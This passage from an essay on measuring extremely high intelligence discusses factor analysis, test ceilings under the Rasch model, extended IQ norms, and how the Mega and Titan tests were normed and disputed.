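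Shalizi offers this as a counterexample, not as a realistic account of the mind. It shows that a large general factor can appear without a general cause, so the factor doesn't prove that such a cause exists. He admits that his imaginary tests fit Spearman's original theory too well, since they passed the check that real tests fail. He compares factor analysis to a stopped watch, which gives no evidence about the time even when it happens to be right. He also doesn't think that *g* appearing to be heritable is evidence of a general cause, because a sum of many separate heritable abilities would be heritable too.

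Like Gould, Shalizi complains that test-makers check new tests against old ones and then cite the agreement as evidence. In one of his randomly generated examples, a single factor described 56 per cent of the variation, and dropping the one test that fitted badly raised this to 68 per cent. The complaint is probably partly right, but this practice can't explain all of the agreement. Spearman found positive correlations in school marks before there were any IQ tests to copy, and Shalizi says that nearly any set of tests of mental skills or knowledge will show them.

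*Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, a reply by the pseudonymous blogger Dalliard, cites an analysis of a well-known test battery in which *g* accounted for 59 per cent of the variation the tests shared, more than nine narrower factors combined. This is a good reason to use *g* as a summary, but it doesn't answer Shalizi's main point, because Thomson's model also produces a dominant factor. Shalizi acknowledges that he hasn't shown that there is no general ability. He also accepts that IQ helps predict things like college grades and salaries, though less well than its supporters claim.

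Two smaller points in his essay are more troubling for tests of the very able. The first is that even if Spearman was right, nobody can calculate a person's exact *g* from their scores. With 11 tests there are 11 equations for each person, but 12 unknowns: one general ability and 11 specific ones. Very high scores could come from a very high general ability, or from a lower one and several strong specific abilities.

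Correlations also shrink in a group selected for high scores. In Shalizi's first random example, two tests correlated at 0.24 among all 1,000 imaginary people, but at only 0.02 among those who scored above 120 on one of them. People in such a group differ less on the test used to select them, so their order on it is a poor guide to their order on the other, even though general ability may matter just as much to them. Agreement between IQ tests across the whole population is therefore weak evidence that they would agree on who comes first.

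### Is 160 twice as far from average as 130?

Suppose that the tests do measure one general ability and rank everyone correctly. Someone with an IQ of 160 is 60 points above average, twice as far as someone with an IQ of 130. This is true on the IQ scale by construction, but it has no clear meaning in terms of ability, because the points come from ranks, and ranks give only the order of people, not the distances between them. Statisticians call this kind of scale ordinal.

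Suppose three people, with IQs of 100, 130 and 160, take two 60-question tests. Most questions on the first test are fairly easy, and most on the second are very hard.

| IQ | Raw score on the easier test | Raw score on the harder test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 5 |
| 130 | 50 | 12 |
| 160 | 53 | 40 |

On the easier test, IQs of 100 and 130 are 20 questions apart, and IQs of 130 and 160 are 3 apart. On the harder test, those gaps are 7 and 28 questions. Both tests would give the same three IQs. Neither shows the true distances between them, because a question isn't a unit of ability and the test-maker decides how many hard questions to include.

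The publisher could also have reported the same ranks as percentiles. The person with an IQ of 130 scores higher than 97.7 per cent of people, and the person with an IQ of 160 scores higher than 99.997 per cent. The average is 50, so the second person is only about 5 per cent further from it. The second person is also about 700 times rarer. "Twice as far", "5 per cent further" and "700 times rarer" all describe the same two people, and the test results give no reason to prefer one description over the others.

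Some mental tasks have natural units, such as the number of digits a person can repeat backwards or the time it takes to react to a light. A tester could say that one person remembers two more digits than another, which is a real quantity. But each task would give its own distances between people, and there is no way to convert digits into milliseconds, let alone into theorems.

The Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by their ability to scratch one another, has a similar problem. Topaz is 8, corundum is 9 and diamond is 10, but the steps aren't equal. In laboratory measurements, diamond is several times harder than corundum. A mineral that scratched diamond would rank above 10, but the scratch test couldn't show how far above.

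## What happens when a test-taker reaches the top of the test?

A test-taker who gets every question right receives the highest score the test can award, and nobody can tell from that score how many harder questions they could have answered. Psychologists call this limit the test's ceiling. Harder questions can raise the ceiling, but not indefinitely, because an IQ ranks the test-taker against other people. The publisher also needs enough people for that comparison, and the world's population is finite.

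### Running out of hard questions

A long-division question separates nine-year-olds fairly well, but it is useless for comparing mathematicians, because they will all get it right. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a formula for this effect in 1960. Hambleton (2025), in *Comparison of CTT and IRT*, places it among the early works of item response theory, which models the chance of a right answer to each question instead of starting from the total score.

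Rasch put people and questions on the same scale. The probability p that a person gets a question right depends only on the gap between the person's ability and the question's difficulty:

p = 1/(1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

When a test-taker's ability equals a question's difficulty, the probability p of a right answer is one half. Each further unit of ability multiplies the odds of a right answer by e (about 2.718), so someone 3 units above a question has odds of about 20 to 1, a probability of 0.95.

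In this model, the amount of information in an answer is p × (1 − p). *Solving Measurement Problems with the Rasch Model* tabulates it for different gaps between ability and difficulty. It is highest, at 0.25, when the person has an even chance of answering correctly. At p = 0.95 it is only about 0.05, because the tester could have predicted the answer. Information from separate questions adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate (its typical error) is 1 divided by the square root of the total.

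For a test of 40 equally hard questions, this gives:

| Ability above the questions | Chance of getting each one right | Standard error | Chance of a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.32 | practically none |
| 1 | 73% | 0.36 | practically none |
| 2 | 88% | 0.49 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 95% | 0.74 | 14% |
| 4 | 98% | 1.19 | 48% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1.94 | 76% |

To measure the person at 3 units as precisely as the person at 0, the tester would need about 220 of these questions, or 40 questions that are 3 units harder.

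Each answer also changes the estimate of a person's ability more near the top of the test. The model's best estimate of how far that ability exceeds the difficulty of the questions is the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. On a 40-question test, going from 20 right to 21 raises the estimate by 0.10. Going from 38 to 39 raises it by 0.72, so a careless slip there lowers the estimate about seven times as much.

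Someone who gets all 40 questions right has no wrong answers to divide by, so the estimate of their ability is infinite. The chance of a perfect score keeps rising with ability, from 76 per cent for a person 5 units above the questions to 99.8 per cent for a person 10 units above, so a perfect score sets no upper limit on ability. It does suggest a lower limit, because someone less than about 2.6 units above the questions would get them all right less than one time in 20. AI developers have the same problem when their models reach the top of a benchmark.

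David Lohman and Megan Foley Nicpon, two specialists in gifted testing, wrote in 2012 that standard errors are commonly two to four times larger for very high scores than for scores near the average. They credited this to Lord's *Applications of Item Response Theory To Practical Testing Problems* (1980). In the example above, the claim holds for people expected to get between about 93 and 98 per cent of the questions right, or 37 to 39 out of 40. At 5 units the error is six times larger. Most real tests include some harder questions, which makes the error grow more slowly, so "two to four times" seems a reasonable rule of thumb for people near the ceiling but not for everyone with a high IQ.

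Test publishers don't always account for how measurement error changes with the score. Harvill (2025), in *Standard Error of Measurement*, recommends using the error at each score level instead of one figure for the whole test. The WISC-V error ranges reproduced in *visualising brightness* are 13 points wide at IQs of both 130 and 150, which suggests that the publisher used a single figure. If the error at 150 were twice the error at 130, the range at 150 would be about 26 points wide.

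One remedy is to write harder questions. With Rasch's model, the tester can place them on the scale without a random sample. The tester finds people who get some of the existing questions and some of the harder ones right, compares their success on each set, and then repeats this with more able people and still harder questions. But errors build up with each step, and the method assumes that all the questions measure the same ability. The tester also can't place a question that nobody has solved, because the data would fit any sufficiently high difficulty, just as a perfect score fits any sufficiently high ability.

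### Running out of people in the norm sample

This kind of chain could show that one person is abler than another, but it wouldn't show how rare either of them is. For an IQ, the publisher needs a norm sample. The WISC-V, Wechsler's test for children, has a sample of 2,200. That is about the size of Terman's, so it should contain about as few very high scorers:

- 145 or above: 2,200 × 0.00135 = 3.0 children
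- 160 or above: 2,200 × 0.0000317 = 0.07 children

The sample therefore has about a 7 per cent chance of including at least one child who belongs at 160 or above. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, the publisher would need to test about 95,000 children.

The shortage is worse than this because the test compares children with others of their own age. It covers ages 6 to 16, so an even spread would put 200 children in each year. Under the usual ranking formula, first place among 200 corresponds to an IQ of 142. To give a higher score, the publisher has to use something other than the ranks within that age group.

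Publishers generally measure how raw scores rise with rank where they have plenty of children, smooth out the differences between neighbouring ages, and extrapolate the curve beyond the highest-scoring child. Most don't extend it very far. According to Houghton Mifflin Harcourt's *Stanford-Binet Intelligence Scales, Fifth Edition*, modern IQs tend to have an upper limit of 150 to 160, while the older ratio-based scores go well past that.

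In *Extended Norms* (2019), Raiford, Courville and colleagues published new tables for the WISC-V after the National Association for Gifted Children asked for a way to identify children with IQs far above 130. The tables raise the highest possible IQ to 210 and the highest score on each part of the test from 19 to 28. Scores on the parts have an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, so 28 is 6 standard deviations above average.

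Here are the top scores for a child who has just turned six on Matrix Reasoning, a set of visual pattern puzzles. The rarities come from the bell curve:

| Raw score | Extended score | Rarity |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 24 | 1 in 650,000 |
| 25 | 26 | 1 in 21 million |
| 26 to 32 | 28 | 1 in 1 billion |

Two more right answers make the child's result about 1,500 times rarer, although the norm sample contains only 2,200 children of all ages. The extended table also has a ceiling, since a child with 26 right answers gets the same score as a child with 32.

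Raiford and colleagues acknowledge that they have little data at the top of the scale. Only 16 children in the norm sample scored 150 or higher on any of the test's composites. The bell curve predicts about one such child for each of the 14 composites the report lists.

They checked the tables on a second sample of 108 highly gifted children, whose results came from psychologists in the association. The extended norms raised the group's average full-scale IQ from 134.9 to 136.3 and its highest from 156 to 162. About 43 per cent of the children gained at least a point, and the report concludes that the extended norms distinguish better among the highly gifted.

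That conclusion seems too strong. Giving extra points to some high scorers would spread them out, even if they were chosen at random. Better evidence would be that the children who gained most also did better on another test, or later in life. Nobody in the sample had a full-scale IQ above 162, so scores above that, up to 210, depend on the curve alone.

Critics made similar objections to earlier tables of this kind. Christoph Perleth and two colleagues complained in a 2000 handbook chapter that publishers construct such extreme norms by extrapolating and smoothing, without data from representative samples. The psychologist Susana Urbina gave curve-fitting as one of several reasons to distrust reported IQs much above 160.

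The Gifted Development Center, an American organisation that employs two of the report's five authors, argues that more children are extremely able than the bell curve predicts. It used a formula in a test manual to calculate scores above 180 for four children. It also cites a personal communication in which Julian Stanley, the psychologist who started the American talent searches, said the searches had found many times the expected number of highly gifted students.

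Ability may well have a longer upper tail than the bell curve, but records from programmes for gifted children can't show how common such children are, because the programmes attract them. A longer tail would be a reason to lower the scores. A deviation IQ of 180 is defined as a rarity of about one in 20 million, so if many more children than that reach the level, the publisher has assigned it too high a score. Hoeflin tried to get round the shortage of data by recruiting large numbers of able volunteers for his Mega and Titan Tests.

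### Running out of people altogether

Even if a publisher could write enough hard questions and test everyone alive, scores would stop at about 195, because the top scorer among 8.2 billion people is only 6.33 standard deviations above average (100 + 15 × 6.33 = 195). Vos Savant's 228 exceeds that limit. Doubling the population would raise the limit by less than two points, because the tail of a bell curve thins out so quickly. Ranking the top scorer against everyone who has ever lived, roughly 100 billion people, would raise it only to about 201.

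The limit is lower for children because they are ranked within their age group. The world has roughly 140 million ten-year-olds, so the top-ranked one would have an IQ of about 185. The extended tables for the WISC-V go up to 210. On the bell curve, about one child in 9 trillion would score that high, and 9 trillion is more than 1,000 times the number of people alive.

A defender of such scores could reply that the bell curve describes an idealised, infinite population. Real people are then a sample from it, and someone far beyond the expected range could turn up by luck. This is coherent, but it makes an IQ of 210 a position on a curve rather than a rank among people. Testers chose the shape of that curve, and they have no data to check it that far out.

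### Giving children tests made for older pupils

Psychologists have a good way to raise the ceiling for children, called above-level testing, in which children take a test made for older pupils. Suppose three children's abilities are 3, 4 and 5 units above the difficulty of the 40 questions on their own year's test. They will get about 38, 39 and 40 right. On a test that is 4 units harder, they will get about 11, 20 and 29 right, so a tester can easily tell them apart. The Jack Kent Cooke Foundation's *Above-Level Testing is an Important Tool for Assessing the Educational Needs* (2018) makes the case for this method with a chart of three students' results on a test for their own grade and on the SAT.

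*History and Development of Above-Level Testing of the Gifted* (Warne, 2012) traces the practice back to the earliest days of gifted education. Stanley (1990) credited the American psychologist Leta Hollingworth with an early use of it. Warne found five common arguments for the method, including that it raises the ceiling, spreads out the scores and improves reliability, but the evidence for them is uneven. The Rasch model supports the reliability argument, at least in theory. For the most able of the three children, the harder test reduces the standard error from 1.94 to 0.36.

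The best-known use is the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which Stanley began at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. According to Fox (1981), he looked for children who did exceptionally well on advanced tests in particular subjects. The children had already ranked in about the top 3% of their age group, according to Gleser (1985). At 12 or 13 they took the SAT, which most Americans take at about 17 when they apply to college. The researchers then followed them into adulthood.

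Lubinski, who co-directs the study, says that children who at age 12 match the average score of college-bound 17- and 18-year-olds can get through a full high-school course in three weeks. Those whose scores are in the top 5 per cent can cover twice as much in that time. The lower-scoring group went on to earn doctorates at about 10 times the usual rate, and the higher-scoring group at about 20 times. The higher-scoring group also had more patents, publications and income.

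These results are good evidence that ordinary school tests miss real differences among very able children. One group later earned doctorates at twice the other's rate, but a test on which both got full marks would not have distinguished them.

It is harder to tell how much of the gap is due to ability. The children weren't a random sample, and Lubinski notes that the programmes they joined also affected the results. A high score may bring opportunities that account for some of the later success. A 2008 analysis cited by Lubinski partly addressed this by comparing people with the same level of degree from similarly prestigious universities. Within the top 1 per cent, those with higher early scores were still more likely to produce creative work decades later. Wai (2023) defends such long follow-ups, arguing that experiments in education are often impractical or unethical. The prediction is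 useful evidence of a test's validity even if the cause remains uncertain.

Hollingworth and Cobb (1928), as Lubinski recounts, followed two groups of children within the top 1 per cent from age 8 to 11, one with IQs close to 145 and the other close to 165. The comparison took account of sex, ethnicity and social background. The 165 group pulled clearly ahead in reading, arithmetic and science. Some of its members reached the ceiling of the school tests, so the real gap was probably larger than the measured one.

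Lubinski concludes that there is no threshold above which more ability stops helping. The follow-ups support this for the scores they covered, but they compare group averages, so they don't show that the child with the highest SAT score will achieve more than the child with the second highest. Lubinski also writes that the top 1 per cent covers more than a third of the full range of ability, presumably counting IQ points from about 135 to about 200. That comparison doesn't mean much, because the points come from ranks and hardly anyone can rank high enough to score above 185.

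The SAT also has a ceiling. Terence Tao scored 760 out of 800 on the mathematics section at age eight, so within a few years the test would have been no more useful for measuring his ability than an ordinary school test.

### Why adults have no older group to borrow from

Above-level testing depends on children improving with age. SAT questions are moderately hard for the average 17-year-old, so test-makers can try them out on plenty of people, and a 12-year-old who scores as well as the average 17-year-old is clearly exceptional. This is a new form of Binet's idea of mental age, and both fail for adults because there is no age at which the average person can answer questions that are hard for an exceptional 30-year-old.

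A tester could instead borrow methods from specialists. Lubinski describes how Microsoft chose researchers for its new laboratory in Beijing. The company gave 2,000 scientists with doctorates a series of increasingly difficult exams in programming and mathematics, cutting the group to 400, then 200, then 20. Those 20 got two-year positions, and 12 later got permanent jobs. Each later round was in effect an above-level test for the people who had passed the one before.

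Exams like these can raise the ceiling considerably, but they require years of training. A 12-year-old can do well on the SAT partly by reasoning out what older pupils have learned, but even a brilliant lawyer would probably fail a graduate exam in algebraic geometry without having studied the subject. The results also rank candidates only against one another, so Microsoft could identify its best 20 applicants without learning how rare they were among all adults. And the exams stop working at the level of the people who write them, or at least of the specialists who try them out.

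### Do mental tests agree less at the top?

Harder tests would be of limited use for finding the smartest person if different tests ranked different people first. Spearman suspected that scores on different mental tests correlate less strongly among able people. In *The Abilities of Man*, he compared ordinary schoolchildren with children whom schools at the time classed as mentally defective. The average correlation between tests was about 0.47 for the ordinary children and 0.78 for the others. He called this the law of diminishing returns, because additional general ability seemed to improve a person's performance on particular tasks by less and less.

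The American psychologists Douglas Detterman and Mark Daniel revived the idea in 1989. They divided people into bands by IQ and found that mental tests correlated with one another about twice as strongly in the lowest band as in the highest. In a 2017 meta-analysis, Diana Blum and Heinz Holling also found that the general factor accounts for less of the variation among abler people.

The effect is hard to measure because correlations shrink in any group selected for similar scores, as in Shalizi's random example. Researchers need to compare groups with the same spread of scores or correct for the difference. Gleser describes a dispute over such a correction in research on precocious children and their parents. The original researchers had estimated how closely the parents' test scores were related to the children's. Vining objected that selecting children for extremely high scores (above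 the 99.97th percentile, by his account) makes the usual estimate too low. His own estimates, which Gleser calls ad hoc, reversed the original conclusion.

Ceilings can also create the appearance of diminishing returns. If average people take an easy test and a hard test of the same ability, their scores vary on both and correlate well. Able people nearly all get full marks on the easy test, so their scores on it barely vary and can't correlate well with their scores on the hard one. Aja Murray, Hannah Dixon and Wendy Johnson argued in 2013 that lopsided scores of this kind could produce the effect even if general ability mattered equally at every level. Spearman's law could still be right, but their objection means that the only good evidence for it comes from tests hard enough to spread out able people's scores, and such tests are scarce.

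Even without diminishing returns, the agreement between tests isn't close enough to identify one smartest person. Suppose everyone alive takes two tests that correlate at 0.8, at every level of ability. The person who comes first on one test, with an IQ of 195, should be expected to score:

100 + 0.8 × 95 = 176

on the other. About 1,700 people in the world would score higher than that. If the tests correlate at 0.5, the winner's expected score on the second test is about 147, and more than 6 million people would score higher. If Spearman was right, the lower figure is closer to the truth at the top than correlations across the whole population would suggest.

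Research on precocious youth gives another reason to doubt a single ranking. Lubinski and Kell (2018) recommend testing able children on mathematical, verbal and spatial ability separately, and measuring differences within the top 1 per cent. They report that long-term forecasts of what children will go on to do are more accurate when they use all three scores. A tester who kept only the total would lose some of this predictive information.

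## Did the tests written for one-in-a-million people work?

The tests that amateurs wrote for one-in-a-million people partly worked. They were hard enough to separate people who would all have scored near the top of an ordinary test, and people who did well on one usually did well on its sequel. But nobody has shown that any score on them identifies one person in a million. The test writers had to rely on volunteers, and only a handful of those scored near that level.

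### Three tests in a magazine

The three best-known tests appeared in *Omni*, an American magazine of popular science and science fiction. Kevin Langdon's Adult Intelligence Test came out in 1979, and Hoeflin's Mega Test and Titan Test followed in April 1985 and April 1990. *Do the Mega and Titan Tests Yield Accurate Results?* (Redvaldsen, 2020) re-examined both of Hoeflin's tests but left out Langdon's because its norming data weren't public.

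The Mega Test has 48 questions: 24 verbal analogies, 12 spatial problems, 6 number series and 6 other numerical problems. The answer to one analogy is "riparian", which goes with "river" as "littoral" goes with "sea". Readers worked at home and posted their answers to Hoeflin. He set no time limit but suggested a maximum of a month. They could use reference books and pocket calculators. Hoeflin wanted to reward reasoning over speed and memory. Allowing books also removed one way to cheat, but it made several analogies easy for anyone with a thesaurus.

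Before printing the test, *Omni* had more than 150 members of high-IQ societies take it, according to Darryl Miyaguchi's website, *Uncommonly Difficult IQ Tests*. The aim was to show that members of the most exclusive societies scored highest. This was weak evidence, because the societies had already chosen their members by test scores.

Hoeflin built the Titan Test from the best problems in six trial tests. It has 24 analogies, 6 number series, 17 spatial problems and one long calculation, and it doesn't allow calculators. An editor at *Omni* turned it down at first, according to Hoeflin's *Editorial* (1988).

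Five of its questions are about ants on the corners of a regular solid, with one ant on each corner. Each ant picks one of the edges at its corner at random, and all the ants walk to the next corner at the same time. The test-taker must find the probability that no two ants meet. On a tetrahedron, each of the four ants has three edges to choose from, which makes 3⁴ = 81 combinations. The ants avoid one another only if they all follow a single loop through the four corners. There are 6 such loops, counting both directions, so the answer is 6/81, or 2/27. The other four questions are the same problem on solids with more corners.

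Even the answer key was hard to get right at this level. One of Hoeflin's trial questions described a box of ten marbles of unknown colours. Someone draws a marble at random, looks at it and puts it back, and after ten draws has seen only white. The question asked for the probability, to the nearest whole percentage, that all ten marbles are white. In a letter of February 1987, now in the Mega Society's archive, a test-taker named Dean Inada argued that several answers were defensible, because the question didn't explain how the marbles got into the box. If every number of white marbles from 0 to 10 was equally likely at the start, the answer is 67 per cent. If a coin toss decided whether each marble was white, it is 7 per cent.

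### How Hoeflin set the norms

Hoeflin had no random sample of the public, so he asked the people who took the Mega Test for their earlier scores on other tests. He used a standard deviation of 16, as do the IQs in the rest of this section unless stated otherwise. On that scale, one person in a million scores 176 or higher. His report on the test's fourth norming, from May 1987, explains how he matched raw scores to IQs:

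1. He took everyone who had reported a score on a particular test, such as the California Test of Mental Maturity.
2. He counted how many of them had reported a given IQ or less. On the California test, nine people had reported 132 or less.
3. He counted the same number of people up from the bottom of that group's Mega Test scores. The ninth-lowest raw score was 7, so he matched a raw score of 7 to an IQ of 132.
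4. He repeated this at 14 levels on five different tests and averaged the results.

This method, called equipercentile equating, is reasonable. It doesn't need a random sample, because the same people took both tests, but it needs honest reports and enough people at each level. Hoeflin thought there was too little data to use above 4.5 standard deviations (an IQ of 172). Between 3.5 and 4.5, the points fell below the straight line he expected, so he recommended using the line instead.

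Hoeflin placed the one-in-a-million mark by counting top scorers. About 90 people had passed the score he took as one in 30,000, and 9 had passed the score he took as one in 300,000. By the same proportion, 3 people should have reached one in a million, which put the mark at 45 correct answers. He wrote that he had to "bend the curve" to make this fit. The calculation assumes that the most able people were no more likely to take the test than those just below them. In the same report, he had criticised his own second norming for making that assumption.

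His other normings gave different marks. The third used a straight line for the whole test, and that line reaches 176 at 39 right.

| Norming | Raw score for one in a million | IQ for a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| First, 1985 | 42 | 184 |
| Third, by 1987 | 39 | 190 |
| Fourth, 1987 | 45 | 183 |
| Sixth, 1989 | 43 | 190 or more |
| Proposal of 1998 | 46 | not stated |

Inada, whose answers hadn't changed, wrote that the latest norming seemed to have made him substantially more intelligent.

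The last row comes from Hoeflin (1998), *Excerpt from a Letter from Ron Hoeflin on Mega Test Renorming*. Hoeflin calculated the norms from 4 right (an IQ of 120) to 39 right (168) by comparison with 222 SAT scores that test-takers had reported. He had rejected SAT scores in 1987 because he thought it somewhat speculative to relate them to the general population. An IQ of 168 is about one person in 94,000, well below the one-in-a-million level the test was meant to identify, so he had to extrapolate above 39 right. He wrote that "opinions vary on how that should be done", and favoured a straight-line extrapolation, which would move the one-in-a-million mark from 43 right back to 46.

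### Redvaldsen's new norms

Redvaldsen went back to the *Omni* readers' results, using a graph the magazine printed in January 1986 to find how many people got each raw score. He counted 3,258 readers. Their average raw score was 15, with a standard deviation of 8.24. The best reader got 45 right, and three others got 44.

To convert these scores, he needed to know the average reader's IQ. He used 121 scores that test-takers had reported from the California, Cattell and Wechsler adult tests. These scores averaged 137.8 on the common scale, and the people who reported them averaged about 17 correct answers on the Mega Test. He therefore matched the overall average of 15 correct answers to an IQ of 137, four points below Hoeflin's figure. He left out 38 scores from the Stanford-Binet, which averaged almost 145, because many were above that test's ceiling for adults and probably came from tests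 taken in childhood.

Redvaldsen then took the 1,566 readers with 15 or more right and spread them, in order of score, over the part of the bell curve above an IQ of 137. By his norms, a raw score of 30 corresponds to an IQ of 147, 40 to 158 and 45 to 170. He concluded that Hoeflin's official scores were too high by 5 points at 20 right, 10 points at 30 and 11 points at 40. These differences have a much larger effect on how rare a score appears to be. John Sununu, then governor of New Hampshire, got 44 right. Under the sixth norming, that was an IQ of 180, or about one person in 3 million. Under Redvaldsen's norms, it is 167, or about one in 71,000.

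Redvaldsen's lower figures are more cautious than Hoeflin's, but they also depend on a strong assumption. On the bell curve, about one person in 96 has an IQ of 137 or more. Matching 1,566 readers to that whole part of the curve treats them as the complete top end of a population of about 151,000:

1,566 × 96.4 ≈ 151,000

The smartest of 151,000 people should have an IQ near 170, which is what Redvaldsen assigns to the reader who got 45 answers right. A population that size should contain only 0.15 people at the one-in-a-million level, so that level is above every score in his data.

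He nevertheless concludes that the test does reach one in a million, at 46, 47 or 48 correct answers. He may be right, because his norms rise by about 2.3 IQ points per question between 42 and 45, and at that rate a perfect score of 48 would correspond to an IQ of 177. But only 14 readers scored 42 or more, and none scored above 45. The IQ of a single top scorer also depends heavily on luck. In nine out of ten populations of 151,000 people, the highest IQ would be between 166 and 180.

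Redvaldsen adds that even if the average reader's IQ was only 131, 45 correct answers would still indicate an IQ of at least 167, and a perfect score would probably indicate 176. At 2.3 IQ points per question, a perfect score would indicate 174.

The biggest uncertainty is who chose to send in answers. Redvaldsen's norms assume that everyone above 137 was equally likely to do so. Hoeflin thought that abler people were more likely to respond, which would make top scorers rarer in the population than the sample suggests. But his sixth norming is right only if this effect was very large. It put the one-in-a-million mark at 43 correct answers, and seven of the *Omni* readers scored that high, whereas Redvaldsen's assumption predicts 0.15. People at that level would have to be more than 40 times as likely to take the test as people above 137 in general. Members of high-IQ societies had a strong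 reason to take it, so some difference is likely, but nobody has measured it.

There is even less data on the Titan Test. Only 391 readers sent in answers, with an average of 11.65 right and a standard deviation of 10.42. Redvaldsen had no earlier IQs for them, so he used eight people who had scored near the average and also reported a Mega score to estimate that 11 right answers corresponded to an IQ of 138. On that basis, the 167 readers who got 11 or more right represent the top of a population of about 19,000, whose ablest member should have an IQ of about 162. One reader got all 48 right, and Redvaldsen gave that score an IQ of at least 168, though his own calculation predicted only an eighth of a person in that band. He concluded that the test can distinguish people up to about one in 100,000 and that its official scores were 3 to 13 points too high.

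He was surprised that the Mega Test seemed to have the higher ceiling, since Hoeflin had designed the Titan to be harder. He suggests that the Titan attracted a more select group, or that solving one question helped people solve similar ones, as with the ants.

### Do the scores agree with other tests?

Redvaldsen calls both tests reliable because any marker would give the same answers the same score, which isn't the usual meaning of the word. The nearest thing to a retest is his list of 83 people who reported scores on both of Hoeflin's tests. Those pairs of scores correlate at about 0.86, which is high enough to rule out luck as the main explanation for the results.

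The Mega and Titan tests still aren't precise enough to rank people at the top. A person's Titan score predicts their Mega score with a typical error of about five questions. Four people who all got 39 right on the Titan got 40, 39, 30 and 21 on the Mega. On Redvaldsen's norms, getting five more questions right, 45 instead of 40, moves a person from one in 7,000 to one in 165,000.

The two tests also have the same author and similar questions, so agreement between their scores doesn't show that they measure general intelligence. To show that, Mega Test scores need to agree with those from conventional IQ tests. Redvaldsen cites correlations of 0.562 with the Cattell test, 0.374 with the Stanford-Binet and only 0.137 with Wechsler's adult test.

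In a letter in the Mega Society (1986) archive, a reader at Johns Hopkins University told Hoeflin that such tests were so unreliable that individual scores were "nearly meaningless". Hoeflin replied that the correlation of 0.62 between his test and Langdon's was rather good, considering how little the test-takers' IQs varied. Correlations do fall when the people tested are similar in ability, as Shalizi's random example showed, and the psychologist Arthur Jensen (1980) made the same point about tests used in hiring.

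Statisticians can correct for a narrow range. If r is the correlation in the group, and u is the standard deviation in the general population divided by the standard deviation in the group, the corrected correlation is:

r × u ÷ √(1 + r² × (u² − 1))

The standard deviations for the groups below come from the earlier scores that Redvaldsen lists, each on its own test's scale.

| Earlier test | Correlation with the Mega Test | Standard deviation in the group | Standard deviation in the population | Corrected correlation |
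|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cattell | 0.562 | 11.4 | 24 | 0.82 |
| Stanford-Binet | 0.374 | 11.9 | 16 | 0.48 |
| Wechsler adult test | 0.137 | 9.9 | 15 | 0.20 |

So Hoeflin's reply works well for the Cattell test, moderately for the Stanford-Binet and hardly at all for the Wechsler. The Wechsler figure could be a fluke, because Redvaldsen lists only 25 people who reported a Wechsler score, and with so few the true correlation in the group could plausibly be anything from about −0.3 to 0.5. The Cattell result may be too favorable, since Hoeflin suspected that the test's standard deviation wasn't really 24. On this evidence, the Mega Test could be a fair measure of general ability, or it could mostly measure something else, such as persistence or a love of puzzles.

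How people came to take the tests also distorts the comparison. In *Reply to Rick Rosner on Comparative Statistics*, Langdon found correlations of 0.35, 0.61 and 0.65 between his test and Hoeflin's Mega Test in three samples. People in the second sample averaged 155 on Langdon's test and about 150 on the Mega. Langdon explained that most of them had taken his test first and had learned of the Mega through societies that admitted them because of their scores on his. Those scores therefore probably included some good luck, which didn't carry over to the Mega.

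The same bias could affect the IQ of 137 that Redvaldsen's norms depend on. Of the 50 Cattell scores he used, 35 were at or above 148, Mensa's entry mark. If people reported the scores that got them into Mensa, their true average IQ was probably somewhat lower.

Effort also varied more than it would on a supervised test. This one can take a month, so a score depends partly on when people decide to stop. Christopher Langan told Miyaguchi that he had aimed to reach the one-in-a-million mark with as little work as possible, and he stopped at 42 right answers, the mark *Omni* had printed. Cedric Stratton, a chemistry professor in Georgia, wrote to Hoeflin that he too had done "just enough", but then found that the Mega Society had changed its standard.

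The psychologist Roger Carlson reviewed the Mega Test in the reference work *Test Critiques* in 1991. He found Hoeflin's approach inventive but accused him of "overinterpreting the weak data of a self-selected sample". The Mega Society quotes this criticism on its admissions page. Carlson thought supervision would make the test more accurate, because scores partly depend on the library a test-taker can use, but he accepted that Hoeflin had no practical way to supervise enough people.

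Redvaldsen replies that skill with dictionaries and encyclopedias probably goes with intelligence. That may answer the point about libraries, but a supervisor also makes sure that test-takers solve the problems themselves. Redvaldsen concludes that psychologists can't use either test in its present form, partly because neither is supervised.

### The argument over the admission mark

Members of the Mega Society argued about many of these problems for years. The society's rules require a score at the one-in-a-million level on a test whose authors credibly claim that it can measure that high. In the 1990s it accepted 43 correct answers on the Mega Test or an IQ of 175 on Langdon's test.

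In November 1996, Langdon argued in the Mega Society's journal that these marks were too low for its one-in-a-million claim. By his calculations, 43 right answers corresponded to an IQ of about 172, or one person in 300,000, and reaching the one-in-a-million level took at least 47. He distrusted Hoeflin's curve near the top, where a careless slip or a slightly faulty question can change the result. Of the 3,920 people who had taken the Mega Test by May 1989, 13 had scored 43 or more and only two 46 or more. Langdon wanted the society either to raise its marks or to stop claiming one in a million.

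A year later, in another article in the Mega Society's archive, he put the one-in-a-million level at 46 and proposed that the society lower its official standard to one in 300,000. He noted that fewer than fifteen people had come within a point of the one-in-a-million level on either author's tests. His proposal would have kept the Mega Test mark at 43 and lowered the mark on his own test from 175 to 172.

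Langdon's argument about the shortage of top scorers seems right, but one of his figures can't be correct. In comparing the two tests, he took the average IQ of the Mega sample to be 152, which is 3.26 standard deviations above the general average. The *Omni* readers presumably made up most of that sample, and Hoeflin had put their average at 141. For the whole sample to average 152, the remaining 660 or so people would have needed to average more than 200.

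In *Excerpt from Chris Cole's Editorial in Noesis #134*, Cole suggested keeping the existing marks while members examined the raw data, and using 43 right for the Titan Test as well. Members also argued about Langan's proposal to count childhood scores. In *High Range Tests*, Cole objected that a childhood ratio IQ of 176 isn't a one-in-a-million score, and that the ordinary tests behind such scores are too easy. He simulated 10,000 people taking three tests of 500 questions each. The easy test separated people well except near the top of his ability scale, while the hard test worked better there but badly below the middle. He concluded that no single test can work well in both ranges. His simulation doesn't support a claim that strong, because all the questions within each test were equally difficult. A test that mixes easy and hard questions, or gives harder questions to people who are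 doing well, can cover a wider range.

Combining two tests might have helped too, since doing very well on both is rarer than doing very well on one. Towers, in *Five Letters from Grady Towers*, calculated the gain for two tests that each have an average of 142 and a standard deviation of 9.5 among their takers, and that correlate at 0.6. Scores of 173 on both would together be worth about 176:

142 + 9.5 × (31 + 31) ÷ (9.5 × √3.2) ≈ 176.7

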